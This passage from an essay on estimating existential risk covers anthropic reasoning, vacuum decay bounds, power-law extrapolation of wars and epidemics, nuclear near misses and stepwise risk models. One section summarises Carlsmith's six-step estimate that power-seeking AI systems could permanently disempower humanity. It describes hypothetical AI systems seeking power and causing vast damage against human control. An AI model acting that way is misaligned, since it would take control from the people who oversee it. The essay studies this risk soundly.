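### Evidence about who one is

The comparison with the dog is incomplete because a fatal eruption, unlike a bark, changes how many people ever live. Thomas's calculation assumes that if Jill knows the chance of an eruption, her credence should equal that chance. Some views about evidence conflict with this assumption when the outcome affects the number of people.

Suppose two possible worlds are equally likely, one with 10 people and one with 100, and Jacob exists in both but has forgotten which person he is. He has a 1 in 10 chance of being Jacob in the small world and a 1 in 100 chance in the large one, so learning that he is Jacob favours the small world by ten to one. Worlds with fatal eruptions have fewer people, so this reasoning raises the probability that people assign to disaster. The doomsday argument works the same way.

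The self-indication assumption removes this effect. Under it, your existence is evidence for worlds with more observers, in proportion to their number. Here that favours the large world by ten to one, which exactly cancels the other factor. Thomas's reply is compatible with this assumption but doesn't depend on it. Thomas thinks people should match their credences to known chances in normal situations, and that they needn't first settle what they should believe if they had no idea who they were.

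Nor does rejecting the self-indication assumption restore the shadow in full. Take two planets that face the same risk of extinction at the end of their first period, either 50 per cent or 10 per cent, with equal credence in each. Every period has the same population and no planet lasts longer than two periods. Someone who finds herself alive in the second period then has three options:

- She can update on survival in the ordinary way. Her credence in the higher risk falls from 50 per cent to 0.5/1.4, or 36 per cent. The self-indication assumption gives the same answer.
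- She can treat herself as a random member of everyone who ever lives on either planet. Her credence then falls to 39 per cent.
- She can treat herself as a random member only of those who live in the second period. If there are so many planets that some are sure to survive, her credence stays at 50 per cent.

Only in the third case, the full shadow, does our survival tell us nothing about how dangerous the past was. A defender of the full shadow must therefore take our being alive now for granted. They can simply assert this, or derive it by assuming both that many planets are inhabited and that we should compare ourselves with only a very narrow group of observers. Philosophers call this group a reference class too, although it consists of observers rather than past events.

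Crisford used Russian roulette to test the claim that you learn nothing from surviving. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and another fires once in 1,000. You pick one at random, pull the trigger and survive. If you have learned nothing, you should not care whether you keep the same gun or switch for a second round. But a player who always keeps the same gun has about a 50 per cent chance of surviving both rounds, while one who always switches has about a 1 in 1,000 chance, because switching guarantees a turn with the dangerous gun. This is a strong reason to count survival as evidence, at least for anyone who has to act on the answer.

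The narrow reference class has a different weakness. It must contain only observers at the same point in history, and Crisford could not find a sensible way to define that point outside a toy model. That point might be 4.5 billion years into a planet's existence, 3.7 billion years into the history of life, or 100,000 years after the first language. Bostrom, one of the three people who proposed the shadow, had written in an earlier book that anthropic conclusions are scientifically respectable when they don't depend much on the choice of reference class, but the shadow depends heavily on that choice.

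Two later papers bear on this premise. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, argues that the logic of selection applies to any set of things whose selection is uncertain, not only to observers. That fits Thomas's use of a dog to stand in for extinction. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, propose conditioning on all of a person's evidence while allowing that it could have been different. They find that the choice of reference class doesn't affect their main conclusions as long as the class is large enough, which doesn't support the narrow class that the shadow depends on.

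Researchers still disagree about whether to take our existence for granted. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) uses the existence of life as evidence about physics, and one of the main objections it considers is that we should take our existence for granted. It replies that a selection effect explains why nobody observes a lifeless world, but not why there is a world with life to observe.

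### Using the Earth's birthday

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), published five years before *Anthropic Shadow*, Tegmark and Bostrom looked for a bound that would be immune to the bias. They were responding to fears that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth by creating a black hole or a "strangelet" that turns ordinary matter into strange matter. It might also trigger vacuum decay, in which empty space collapses to a lower energy state and the collapse spreads at the speed of light. The usual reassurance was that cosmic rays cause similar collisions in nature, and the Earth is still here. Tegmark and Bostrom replied that the average region of space might be sterilised every 10,000 years and ours might simply have been lucky.

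For most of these dangers, researchers have looked at objects whose destruction would not have affected life on Earth. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has become a black hole or a lump of strange matter in 4.6 billion years. Astronomers have also seen intact planets pass in front of other stars, and many stars are more than 10 billion years old. But this evidence does not cover vacuum decay, because its light would reach us at the same moment as the destruction.

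They therefore turned to the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay were common, few regions would last long enough to form planets so late, and most civilisations would live on planets older than ours. Write $f(t)$ for the rate at which habitable planets form at time $t$ after the Big Bang, and $\tau$ for the average time before a catastrophe strikes. The formation dates that observers find should then follow

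$$f^*(t) \propto f(t)\,e^{-t/\tau}$$

The exponential is the chance that a region is still intact at time $t$. Any further delay before observers evolve affects every formation date equally and cancels out. With $\tau$ at 2.5 billion years, only 5 per cent of observers would find that their planet had formed as late as the Earth did. The figure falls to 1 per cent at 1.6 billion years and 0.1 per cent at 1.1 billion. Tegmark and Bostrom concluded that sterilising catastrophes happen at most about once in a billion years. The bound doesn't cover dangers that depend on human technology, such as nuclear war.

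The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent, in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, objected to the exponential factor. If disasters strike existing planets at a constant rate, a planet that formed late has the same chance of surviving its first few billion years as one that formed early, so the formation date gives no information about the rate. The factor makes sense only if a catastrophe can also prevent a planet from forming later. But an asteroid can't hit a planet that doesn't exist yet, and a passing black hole would probably leave the area before one formed.

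Vacuum decay is different, because it would leave a region where no planet could ever form. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for pointing out loopholes in the first version, and they use the Earth's formation date only for vacuum decay. Kent's objection barely weakens that narrower use.

Kent also challenged their figure for accelerators. They had assumed that natural collisions were at least 1,000 times as likely to cause disaster as accelerator collisions, and so put the annual risk from accelerators below 1 in a trillion. Kent pointed out that the ratio is only 10 under the most cautious assumptions in the report they relied on. This would raise the upper limit on the annual risk to 1 in 10 billion.

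Thomas has a more basic objection, which applies even to vacuum decay. This region of space has lasted 13.7 billion years, which is itself evidence that vacuum decay is rare, but Tegmark and Bostrom treated the evolution of observers as background and asked only what the late date adds. Thomas uses all the evidence, assumes that the timing of planets and observers is otherwise independent of vacuum decay, and gets back the simple survival formula $e^{-13.7/\tau}$, with $\tau$ in billions of years. At the same 5 per cent level, $\tau$ must be at least 4.5 billion years. This is roughly the rule of three, and it is a tighter bound than Tegmark and Bostrom's. On either figure, the chance of vacuum decay in the next century is less than 1 in 25 million, so the dispute makes little practical difference.

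### Waiting for observers to appear

The correction matters more for the 200,000-year record of *Homo sapiens*. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues worried that a species may need a long time to develop before its members can study fossils and date their own past. If that development takes 200,000 years, anyone who checks will find at least 200,000 years of survival, however dangerous the world is.

They therefore added a waiting time $S$, from the origin of the species to the point at which its members become observers in this sense. In the simplest version, which Thomas examines, $S$ is a fixed number of years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues took it as given that the species had survived that long, so only the years since then counted as evidence. For an annual extinction rate $\mu$ and a record of $T$ years, the likelihood changes from $e^{-\mu T}$ to

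$$e^{-\mu(T-S)}$$

If humans became observers after 100,000 years, half of the record can't be used as evidence, and the bound weakens from 1 in 14,000 a year to about 1 in 7,000. If they became observers only recently, $T-S$ is close to zero and the record doesn't rule out any extinction rate.

Thomas objects that this discards evidence. The fact that humans lasted long enough to become observers is itself a reason to think the extinction rate is low. We also know that they became observers before now and are still alive. The probability of all this together is

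$$P(S \le T \mid \text{survival to } T) \times e^{-\mu T}$$

The first factor is the chance that a species which survives this long will have produced observers by now. Thomas assumes, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues did, that this chance doesn't depend on the extinction rate. It therefore cancels out when we compare rates, which leaves the original likelihood. The uncorrected bounds still hold, including the limit of 1 in 14,000 a year.

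That assumption could be wrong. If frequent natural disasters also held back the development of intelligence, the first factor would be larger at low extinction rates, and the existence of observers today would be further evidence of safety. If disasters somehow sped up the development of intelligence, the evidence would be weaker. In both cases, the correction would depend on facts about evolution, not on the fact that no one can observe their own extinction.

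### Craters on the Moon

Counting craters of known age on the Moon would avoid survival bias in estimates of how often asteroids and comets hit the Earth. They strike the Moon too, but an impact there would not have stopped humans from evolving. Old craters also last longer on the Moon because erosion is far weaker. The count would need to be adjusted for the Moon's smaller size and weaker gravity.

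In 2010, Ćirković and colleagues thought this would work better in theory than in practice. At the time, scientists could not precisely date a large set of lunar craters, and most large craters came from a period of unusually heavy bombardment about 4 billion years ago. Researchers could compare crater sizes on different bodies without dating them, but that would give only long-term averages and could miss changes in the impact rate.

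A good lunar record would also test the two views. Someone who believes in the shadow should expect the Moon to have had more large impacts than the Earth's record suggests, while Thomas's Jack should expect the two records to match. If the Moon's rate turned out to be much higher, Jack would have better evidence than the Earth's record alone, and he would have to conclude that the Earth had been lucky and raise his estimate. One such surprise would not show that his earlier reasoning was wrong, because unlikely results sometimes happen, as when a fair coin lands tails ten times in a row.

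Astronomers can get other evidence of this kind by counting exploding stars in other galaxies and by searching for asteroids near the Earth, which by 2010 was already more useful than counting craters for estimating the impact hazard. The frequency of supervolcanic eruptions is harder to estimate this way, because it depends on the Earth's own interior. But humanity's chance of surviving one may be much higher than the 0.1 in the original example. Ćirković and colleagues noted that the Toba eruption had conceivably reduced humanity to about 1,000 people, though evidence from South Africa suggests that some communities came through it well. If humans would survive nine such eruptions in ten, even someone who accepts the anthropic shadow argument should raise the estimated rate by no more than 11 per cent.

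## Inference from smaller disasters and near misses

Smaller disasters, unlike existential catastrophes, have left long records. Wars and epidemics have killed millions of people, and false alarms have put nuclear forces on alert. Researchers use these events to estimate the likelihood of a much worse disaster. The data are sometimes good, and most of the uncertainty comes from extrapolating from these events to extinction.

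### Extending a curve to extinction

Small wars are much more common than large ones. If the relationship between size and frequency is regular enough, an analyst can fit a curve to the wars on record and read off the probability of a war larger than any so far. The usual choice is a power law. Among events that kill more than $x_0$ people, the share that kill more than $x$ is

$$P(X > x) = \left(\frac{x}{x_0}\right)^{-a}$$

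The exponent $a$ determines how quickly large events become rare, since each tenfold increase in deaths divides the probability by $10^a$. With $a = 1$, events ten times as deadly are a tenth as frequent, roughly the pattern Steinhardt found in his list of catastrophes.

A small change in the exponent greatly changes the estimated share of events that reach a much higher death toll. The table starts from events that kill more than 100,000 people and gives the share that would kill 8 billion, a toll 80,000 times as high.

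| Exponent $a$ | Effect of a tenfold rise in deaths | Share that would kill 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Probability divided by 3.2 | 0.35% |
| 0.7 | Probability divided by 5 | 0.04% |
| 1 | Probability divided by 10 | 0.001% |

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 conflicts between AD 1 and 2015 that each killed more than 3,000 people. They scaled the death tolls to the modern world population of 7.2 billion, so a war that killed 1 per cent of humanity in the year 800 counts as 72 million deaths. They modelled the conflicts with more than 145,000 scaled deaths using a curve that becomes a power law for large wars. The power law's exponent was about 0.63 with the scaled death tolls and 0.67 with the original ones. Randomly removing up to a tenth of the large conflicts almost never raised the exponent above 1.

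An exponent below 1 has a strange consequence. As wars get larger, they become rarer too slowly to offset their size, so the expected number of deaths is infinite. Cirillo and Taleb pointed out that the annihilation of humanity would then be "just a matter of time". But no war can kill more people than exist, so the curve has to bend before it reaches the world population. They built in this limit by transforming each death toll $y$:

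$$\varphi(y) = L - H \log\left(\frac{H-y}{H-L}\right)$$

Here $L$ is the threshold of 145,000 deaths and $H$ is the world population. For most wars $\varphi(y)$ is almost the same as $y$, but it grows without limit as $y$ approaches $H$. Cirillo and Taleb fitted the curve to the transformed figures and converted the results back. The expected toll of a conflict above the threshold was 37 million, about twice the average in the record. They call this the "shadow mean", a term unrelated to the anthropic shadow. It is higher than the recorded average because a few enormous wars dominate the average, and a record of this length probably lacks the worst of them.

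This method is useful for estimating the average war but cannot give the risk of extinction. With the fitted values, a conflict above the threshold has a 0.28 per cent chance of killing half of humanity if the curve has no limit and a 0.23 per cent chance if it does. The chance of killing everyone is 0.18 per cent without a limit and exactly zero with one. The zero comes from the choice of transformation, so it would have been the same whatever wars had been fought.

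Epidemics have a similar exponent. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) collected data on 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, 182 of them with known death tolls. They left out later ones because vaccines and treatments had changed how epidemics end. They measured an epidemic's intensity as the share of the world's people it killed per year, and found an exponent of 0.71. They assumed that the curve kept the same shape throughout, but the number of epidemics per year varied ninefold. The annual chance of an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza has therefore ranged from about 0.3 to 1.9 per cent. It is now near the bottom of that range, at about one in 400.

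In a conference abstract from the same year, Marani and colleagues extended the curve to a pandemic that kills most of the world's population. Assuming that a vaccine or treatment takes a year to arrive, they estimated that such a pandemic would occur at least once every 12,000 years on average, which is a chance of about 0.8 per cent per century. The 1918 influenza, the most intense epidemic in their data, killed about 6 people in every 1,000 per year. An epidemic that killed half of humanity in a year would be almost 90 times as intense, and they had no observations in that range.

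Both curves may bend well before extinction. A pathogen would have to reach remote islands and people who had isolated themselves, and armies usually stop when one side surrenders. These obstacles have little effect on whether a war kills one million people or ten million, so a curve fitted to such wars carries no information about them. The worst conflict in Cirillo and Taleb's data, the wars of China's Three Kingdoms period, killed 19 per cent of the world's people. Killing everyone would require only about five times as many deaths, but the last survivors would be much harder to kill than the first victims.

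The curve may instead understate how deadly a war can now be, because most of the conflicts in Cirillo and Taleb's data took place before nuclear weapons existed. They noted that a war in ancient Italy could not have affected people in Australia, whereas a modern war could spread across the world.

### How likely a catastrophe is to be existential

Analysts can avoid relying on a single curve by estimating separately how likely a disaster is to begin and how bad it would be. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, set out this approach in a 2020 reply to a review of estimation methods. The probability of existential catastrophe from a given kind of event is

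$$P_{EC} = P_1 \times P_2, \qquad P_2 = P(S \ge S_T)$$

$P_1$ is the probability of the initial event, such as a nuclear war. $P_2$ is the probability that its severity $S$ would reach the threshold $S_T$ at which a catastrophe becomes existential. For extinction, the threshold is everyone's death. For permanent collapse, nobody knows whether the deaths of 90 per cent of humanity would be enough, or even 99 per cent. The definition of "existential catastrophe" is also open to dispute. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) noted in *Existential Risk Assessment*, their reply to Baum, that such a term can carry a value judgement as well as a description.

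In the case of nuclear war, $P_2$ is much less certain than $P_1$. Laplace's rule and Rethink Priorities' estimate both put $P_1$ close to 1 per cent a year. For $P_2$, the only nuclear war so far involved two bombs, so it is little help in predicting the effects of a war with thousands. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, argues that such a war would not be an existential catastrophe, although he considers its consequences highly uncertain. If $P_1$ is 1 per cent and one nuclear war in a thousand causes extinction, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assume, the annual risk is 1 in 100,000. If one in a hundred does, the risk is 1 in 10,000, and we can't tell from the record of past wars which assumption is closer to the truth.

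Much of the uncertainty about $P_2$ comes from nuclear winter, the cooling from smoke that Sagan and his colleagues expected. For nuclear winter to end humanity, a war would have to burn many cities, the fires would have to lift enough smoke high into the atmosphere, and the smoke would have to stay there long enough to ruin harvests. Stored food, fishing and the remaining farmland would then have to be too little to support even a small population anywhere. An analyst has to estimate the chance of each step given the ones before it. If each of the four estimates could be wrong by a factor of four, their product could be wrong by a factor of more than 250 in either direction.

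Volcanic eruptions and large wildfires provide some evidence about smoke and cooling. The closest evidence about survivors' prospects comes from past disasters. European governments, churches and trade survived the Black Death, and the population eventually recovered. The western Roman Empire and many Maya cities collapsed more completely, but people went on farming in both regions and new states formed there. These cases suggest that losing a large share of its people, or its government, does not always ruin a society permanently.

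Past recoveries from smaller disasters are weaker evidence about recovery from a global catastrophe. After a regional collapse, people elsewhere still had seeds, tools and books, but a global collapse might leave no region unaffected. The Black Death spared fields and buildings, so survivors had more land each, whereas a nuclear winter would destroy the harvests survivors needed. Most medieval Europeans also knew how to grow food, unlike most people in rich countries today.

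Even if historians agreed on 30 comparable collapses, all followed by recovery, the rule of three would only put the chance of permanent collapse below 10 per cent. The Toba eruption would be a more extreme case if it really reduced humanity to about 1,000 people. But the survivors were already hunter-gatherers, and their descendants did not build cities for tens of thousands of years.

### Near misses with nuclear weapons

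A near miss is an event that could have led to a catastrophe but did not. Near misses help us estimate $P_1$ because they show how often the early steps towards a disaster occur. The best-known collection for nuclear war is *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a report for the British think tank Chatham House. It covers 13 cases between 1962 and 2002 in which a state came close to using nuclear weapons.

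Five of the 13 cases involved an escalating conflict, such as the 1973 Arab–Israeli war or the 1999 Kargil crisis between India and Pakistan. Others began with a mistake. In November 1979 an exercise tape caused a nuclear alert at NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command, and a faulty computer chip caused another in June 1980. In 1995 Russia misidentified a research rocket launched from Norway. Four of the cases date from October and November 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis and its aftermath.

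Historians disagree about how close some of these incidents came to nuclear use. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet Union sent four submarines to the Atlantic. *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (Lewis and Aghlani, 2016) states that all four had authority to launch a nuclear attack without central approval. American forces dropped depth charges to make one of them surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo.

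*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) describes two versions of what happened on board. In one, the commander, Valentin Savitsky, ordered the crew to ready the torpedo, and a second officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow the launch. In the other, Arkhipov helped calm Savitsky down, but the submarine was never close to firing.

The list of known incidents is also incomplete. The political scientist Andrew Bennett points out that secrecy biases it and that the true number of close calls is presumably higher. Lewis and colleagues found little public information about incidents in China or North Korea, and warned against taking this as a sign of safety.

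### From a count to an annual probability

If $N$ incidents occur in $T$ years and each has a chance $q$ of leading to nuclear war, the average annual probability of nuclear war is roughly $Nq/T$. For 13 incidents in 81 years, this is 0.16 per cent if $q$ is 1 per cent and 1.6 per cent if $q$ is 10 per cent.

None of the incidents led to nuclear war, which limits $q$. If $q$ were above 21 per cent, there would be less than a 5 per cent chance that all 13 would end without one. Baum and colleagues compiled a longer list of 60 incidents, one of which is the Second World War. The other 59 lower the limit on $q$ to about 5 per cent. But multiplying each limit by the number of incidents per year gives a maximum annual probability of 3.3 per cent for the short list and 3.6 per cent for the long one. Both are close to the 3.7 per cent we get from 81 years without a nuclear war, without using either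 list. Counting near misses therefore adds little unless someone can also judge how close each one came to nuclear war. Baum and colleagues declined to estimate a probability of nuclear war because experts disagree about how close the incidents came.

The engineer Martin Hellman did make such judgements. In *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope* (2012), he describes breaking one route to nuclear war, a crisis over Cuba, into four steps. *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009) lists the three events he counted as possible triggers: the American missiles deployed in Turkey from 1961, a threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and a plan for missile defences in eastern Europe.

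| Step | Hellman's estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| An event that could start a crisis | 6% a year | Three events in 50 years |
| The event causes a major crisis | 33% | One of the three events |
| Someone uses a nuclear weapon in the crisis | 10–50% | Judgement, based on 1962 |
| Nuclear use grows into full-scale war | 10–50% | Implied by his final range |

Multiplying the estimates for the four steps gives Hellman's range of 0.02 to 0.5 per cent a year for full-scale nuclear war, or 2 to 39 per cent over a century. He considers this a lower bound because it leaves out wars that start in any way other than a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis.

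Hellman's estimate is a lower bound only if its inputs are right, and they are based on very few events. Three events in 50 years are statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1.2 to 17.5 per cent a year. One crisis from three events is compatible with a chance anywhere from 1 to 91 per cent. Hellman also had to decide which events counted as possible triggers, and the last two steps rest on judgement. The model is useful mainly because it separates these assumptions, so a critic can challenge one without rejecting the rest.

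Hellman has since used a simpler approach to estimate the risk at about 1 per cent a year. In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2022), he compared the danger before Russia's invasion of Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once every 15 years, and the danger during the war to playing once a year. With a six-chamber revolver, that is a rise from about 1 per cent a year to 17 per cent. The next three years passed without a nuclear war, but this is only weak evidence against his estimate, because even the higher rate gives a 58 per cent chance of three years without one.

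### Luck or working safeguards

Lewis and colleagues concluded that the world had been lucky. In their view, individuals had on several occasions prevented nuclear use by disobeying protocol, and the risk was higher than most people had thought. Baum and colleagues cite an opposing view from the French strategist Bruno Tertrais, who argued in 2017 that no incident since the Second World War had come close to nuclear war. On that reading, the incidents are evidence that safeguards work.

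A near miss is evidence both that safeguards work and that they are needed often. Suppose that safeguards are either weak, with a 20 per cent chance that an incident leads to war, or strong, with a 1 per cent chance. The probability that 13 incidents all end safely is 5.5 per cent if safeguards are weak and 88 per cent if they are strong, so the outcomes favour strong safeguards by 16 to 1. But the number of incidents also shows how often safeguards have to work. Someone who had assumed only two incidents, each with a 10 per cent chance of war, should raise their estimate of the risk on learning that there were 13, unless they also lower the chance per incident to below about 1.5 per cent.

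Which view an incident supports depends on what kept it from escalating. In 1960 an American early-warning system reported a Soviet missile attack with near certainty after its radar picked up the rising moon. Officers worked out that the alarm was false because no other warning system had detected anything. A second source of information exists to catch such errors, so the incident supports the view that safeguards work. If Arkhipov did veto a launch, the submarine incident supports the other view, because the outcome depended on which officers were on board.

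Someone who trusts the safeguards could reply that human caution is one of them, and that luck is a poor explanation for so many safe outcomes in a row. Lewis and colleagues accepted that people's judgements had so far favoured caution, but asked how long this could last and whether it would hold in every country with nuclear weapons.

Near misses can also change the risk they are used to measure, by prompting countries to add safeguards. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link, the hotline. If such safeguards work, old incidents overstate the present danger. Lewis and colleagues doubted that the hotline had helped that much, because leaders still distrust one another and may have only minutes to act on a mistaken warning. Nine of their 13 cases happened after it was set up, though three of those nine involved Israel, India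 or Pakistan, which the hotline does not connect.

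## Risk models and the chance that the model is wrong

Hellman could count past events for the first two steps of his model of nuclear war. Where there are no such events to count, analysts have to work from a danger's possible causes. As Hellman did, they estimate the chance of each step towards catastrophe given the earlier ones, and multiply. For three steps, the rule is

$$P(S_1, S_2, S_3) = P(S_1) \times P(S_2 \mid S_1) \times P(S_3 \mid S_1, S_2)$$

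The rule itself is exact. Errors come from the probabilities people put into it and from the routes to catastrophe they leave out.

### Carlsmith's six steps

A much-discussed example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which Carlsmith wrote while working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He estimated the probability that by 2070 humanity will permanently lose power to AI systems it can no longer control. The worry is that a capable system with the wrong objectives would have a reason to seek power, because power helps with almost any objective.

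His argument concerns systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness, which he calls APS systems. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand what gaining power over people would allow them to do.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability given the earlier steps | Product so far |
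|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
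| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

These conditional probabilities are easy to misread as overall ones. The 40 per cent in the fifth row is the chance that AI will disempower humanity if people have already deployed dangerous systems and the damage has passed $1 trillion, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

Carlsmith gave reasons for each figure, but the figures are all judgements. He put the third step at 40 per cent partly because he expected testing to expose many dangerous systems before anyone released them. For the fourth step, he expected smaller failures to give some warning, but he doubted that every developer would respond. When he tried low and high values for all the steps, the product ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent. His central estimate also moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

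In May 2022 he added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. He didn't update the figures for the six steps, so readers can't tell which of those estimates had changed. Raising both of the 40 per cent steps to 56 per cent would be enough, but so would many other changes. In November 2025, shortly before joining the AI company Anthropic, he wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that AI had a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. That figure has no end date and is not limited to power-seeking, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier ones.

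Listing the steps helps to locate disagreements. In 2023 a group of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, gave median probabilities of 80, 90, 58, 25, 5 and 40 per cent for the same six steps. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith's account of the exercise, shows that their probabilities were higher than his for the first three steps and much lower for the last three. The largest proportional gap is at the fifth step, where their figure is an eighth of his. Most of the dispute is therefore about whether people could contain AI systems that had already done enormous damage. After reading the forecasters' arguments, Carlsmith lowered his estimate only somewhat. He thought their 40 per cent for the last step reflected a view about ethics more than a forecast.

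### How splitting a risk can lower the estimate

The superforecasters' median estimates for the six steps multiply to about 0.2 per cent, but their direct estimate for all six together was 1 per cent. Part of this gap may be arithmetical, since multiplying a group's medians does not generally give the median of its members' products. But critics of stepwise models would also predict that the multiplied figure would be lower than the direct estimate.

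Carlsmith warned that the result may depend too much on the number of steps, because people are reluctant to give any step a very high probability. An analyst who never goes above 90 per cent would give six practically certain steps a combined probability of at most 53 per cent, and twenty such steps at most 12 per cent.

He also warned that when people estimate the chance of a later step, they may not fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose that AI systems are equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and that each of three steps towards catastrophe has a 90 per cent chance if they are hard to control and a 10 per cent chance if they are easy. Beforehand, each step looks 50 per cent likely, so a careless analyst multiplies the three 50 per cent chances together and gets 12.5 per cent. But if the first step happens, control is probably hard, and the chance of the second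 step rises to 82 per cent. If the second also happens, the chance of the third is 89 per cent. The correct chance of all three is 36.5 per cent, almost three times the careless estimate.

The forecaster Nate Silver may have made this mistake in 2015, when he gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. The blogger titotal recounts in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that Silver listed six stages and gave Trump a 50 per cent chance of surviving each. A candidate who has survived several stages is probably stronger than he first seemed, so his chances at the later ones should be higher. Trump's nomination doesn't prove that 2 per cent was wrong, but Silver later acknowledged that his reasoning had been faulty.

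People who estimate the outcome in one go can overlook how many separate things have to go wrong. They also often judge a detailed story to be more probable than one of its parts, a mistake called the conjunction fallacy. Carlsmith tried a version with only three steps, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which again gave about 5 per cent. The match with his six-step estimate is only weakly reassuring, because he was already used to thinking in six steps and had tried to make his answers consistent.

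*Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* objects to Carlsmith's decision to list the things that must go wrong for a catastrophe to occur, because every extra step on such a list makes humanity look safer. The reviewer would rather ask how humanity could reach a state in which existential catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If this takes four achievements, each with an 80 per cent chance given the earlier ones, humanity has a 41 per cent chance of getting there, and every extra requirement lowers that chance. The other 59 per cent includes futures in which people survive for a long time without ever becoming secure, as well as catastrophes. Even so, listing the requirements for safety will probably leave someone more worried than listing the requirements for disaster.

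### Routes left off the list

Even a perfect product covers only the route that the analyst described. The total risk also includes every other route:

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(\text{catastrophe by the listed route}) + P(\text{catastrophe by any other route})$$

Carlsmith therefore called estimates based on his six steps lower bounds. A laboratory might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. Someone might deploy a dangerous system by accident, even if nobody found it attractive. A system might also seek power without having all three of the properties he listed. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. As with Hellman's estimate for nuclear war, multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives a lower bound only if those probabilities are right. Rohin Shah, who put his own figures on the same six claims in the Alignment Newsletter,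 got 3 per cent and then decided that 4 was closer.

That small addition covers only other forms of power-seeking by AI, and leaves out catastrophes such as those in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest, tried to cover every kind of catastrophe related to artificial general intelligence. Assuming that people develop such intelligence by 2070, it put the risk of existential catastrophe at about 6 per cent from loss of control and about 12 per cent from all such causes. On those figures, a model that covered only loss of control would leave out about half the risk.

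### When the argument behind a number may be flawed

An analyst can also make a mistake without knowing it. This matters most when the published risk is tiny. Suppose a report concludes that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of causing a catastrophe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is the probability of catastrophe only if the report's argument is sound. Write $X$ for the catastrophe and $A$ for the argument being sound. The overall probability is then

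$$P(X) = P(A)\,P(X \mid A) + P(\neg A)\,P(X \mid \neg A)$$

The report gives only $P(X \mid A)$, the one in a billion chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose there is a 0.1 per cent chance that the argument is flawed, and that if it is, the chance of catastrophe is one in 10,000. The chance that the argument is sound and the catastrophe happens is just under one in a billion. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is 0.001 × 0.0001, or one in ten million. The overall risk is therefore about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the report's argument would almost certainly have been flawed.

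Even a proof that X is impossible only sets $P(X \mid A)$ to zero and leaves the second term unchanged. Teller and his colleagues argued in 1946 that a nuclear explosion could not ignite the atmosphere, but anyone relying on that argument still faced the risk that it contained an error.

Doubt about an argument can either raise or lower a moderate estimate of risk. Someone who thinks there is an even chance that Carlsmith's model is badly wrong should lower its 5 per cent estimate to 3 per cent if they would otherwise put the risk at 1 per cent, or raise it to 12.5 per cent if they would otherwise put it at 20 per cent. A claimed risk of one in a billion is so close to zero that taking nearly any alternative estimate into account raises it. For the same reason, doubt about an argument that something is almost certain lowers its probability.

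### How often scientific arguments fail

Ord and colleagues looked for evidence on $P(\neg A)$ in the record of scientific mistakes. About one paper in 16,000 in MEDLINE, a large database of medical research, is retracted. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. About 62 per cent of retractions between 1982 and 2002 followed honest errors rather than misconduct. Ord and colleagues treat the retraction rate as a lower bound because a paper can be seriously flawed and never be retracted. They also accept that physics may be less prone to error than medicine.

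They divide an argument into its theory ($T$), its model ($M$) and its calculations ($C$), and estimate the chance that all three are good enough:

$$P(A) = P(T) \times P(M \mid T) \times P(C)$$

To predict whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer takes a theory of gravity, builds a model from the measured positions and speeds of particular bodies, and then calculates their paths. Something can go wrong at each stage:

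- Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age failed because of its theory. He calculated from the planet's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, when nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat inside it. The true age is more than a hundred times greater.
- The designers of the American Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 had an inadequate model. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons but got 15, because they had left out the contribution of lithium-7, one of the bomb's ingredients. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of the crew.
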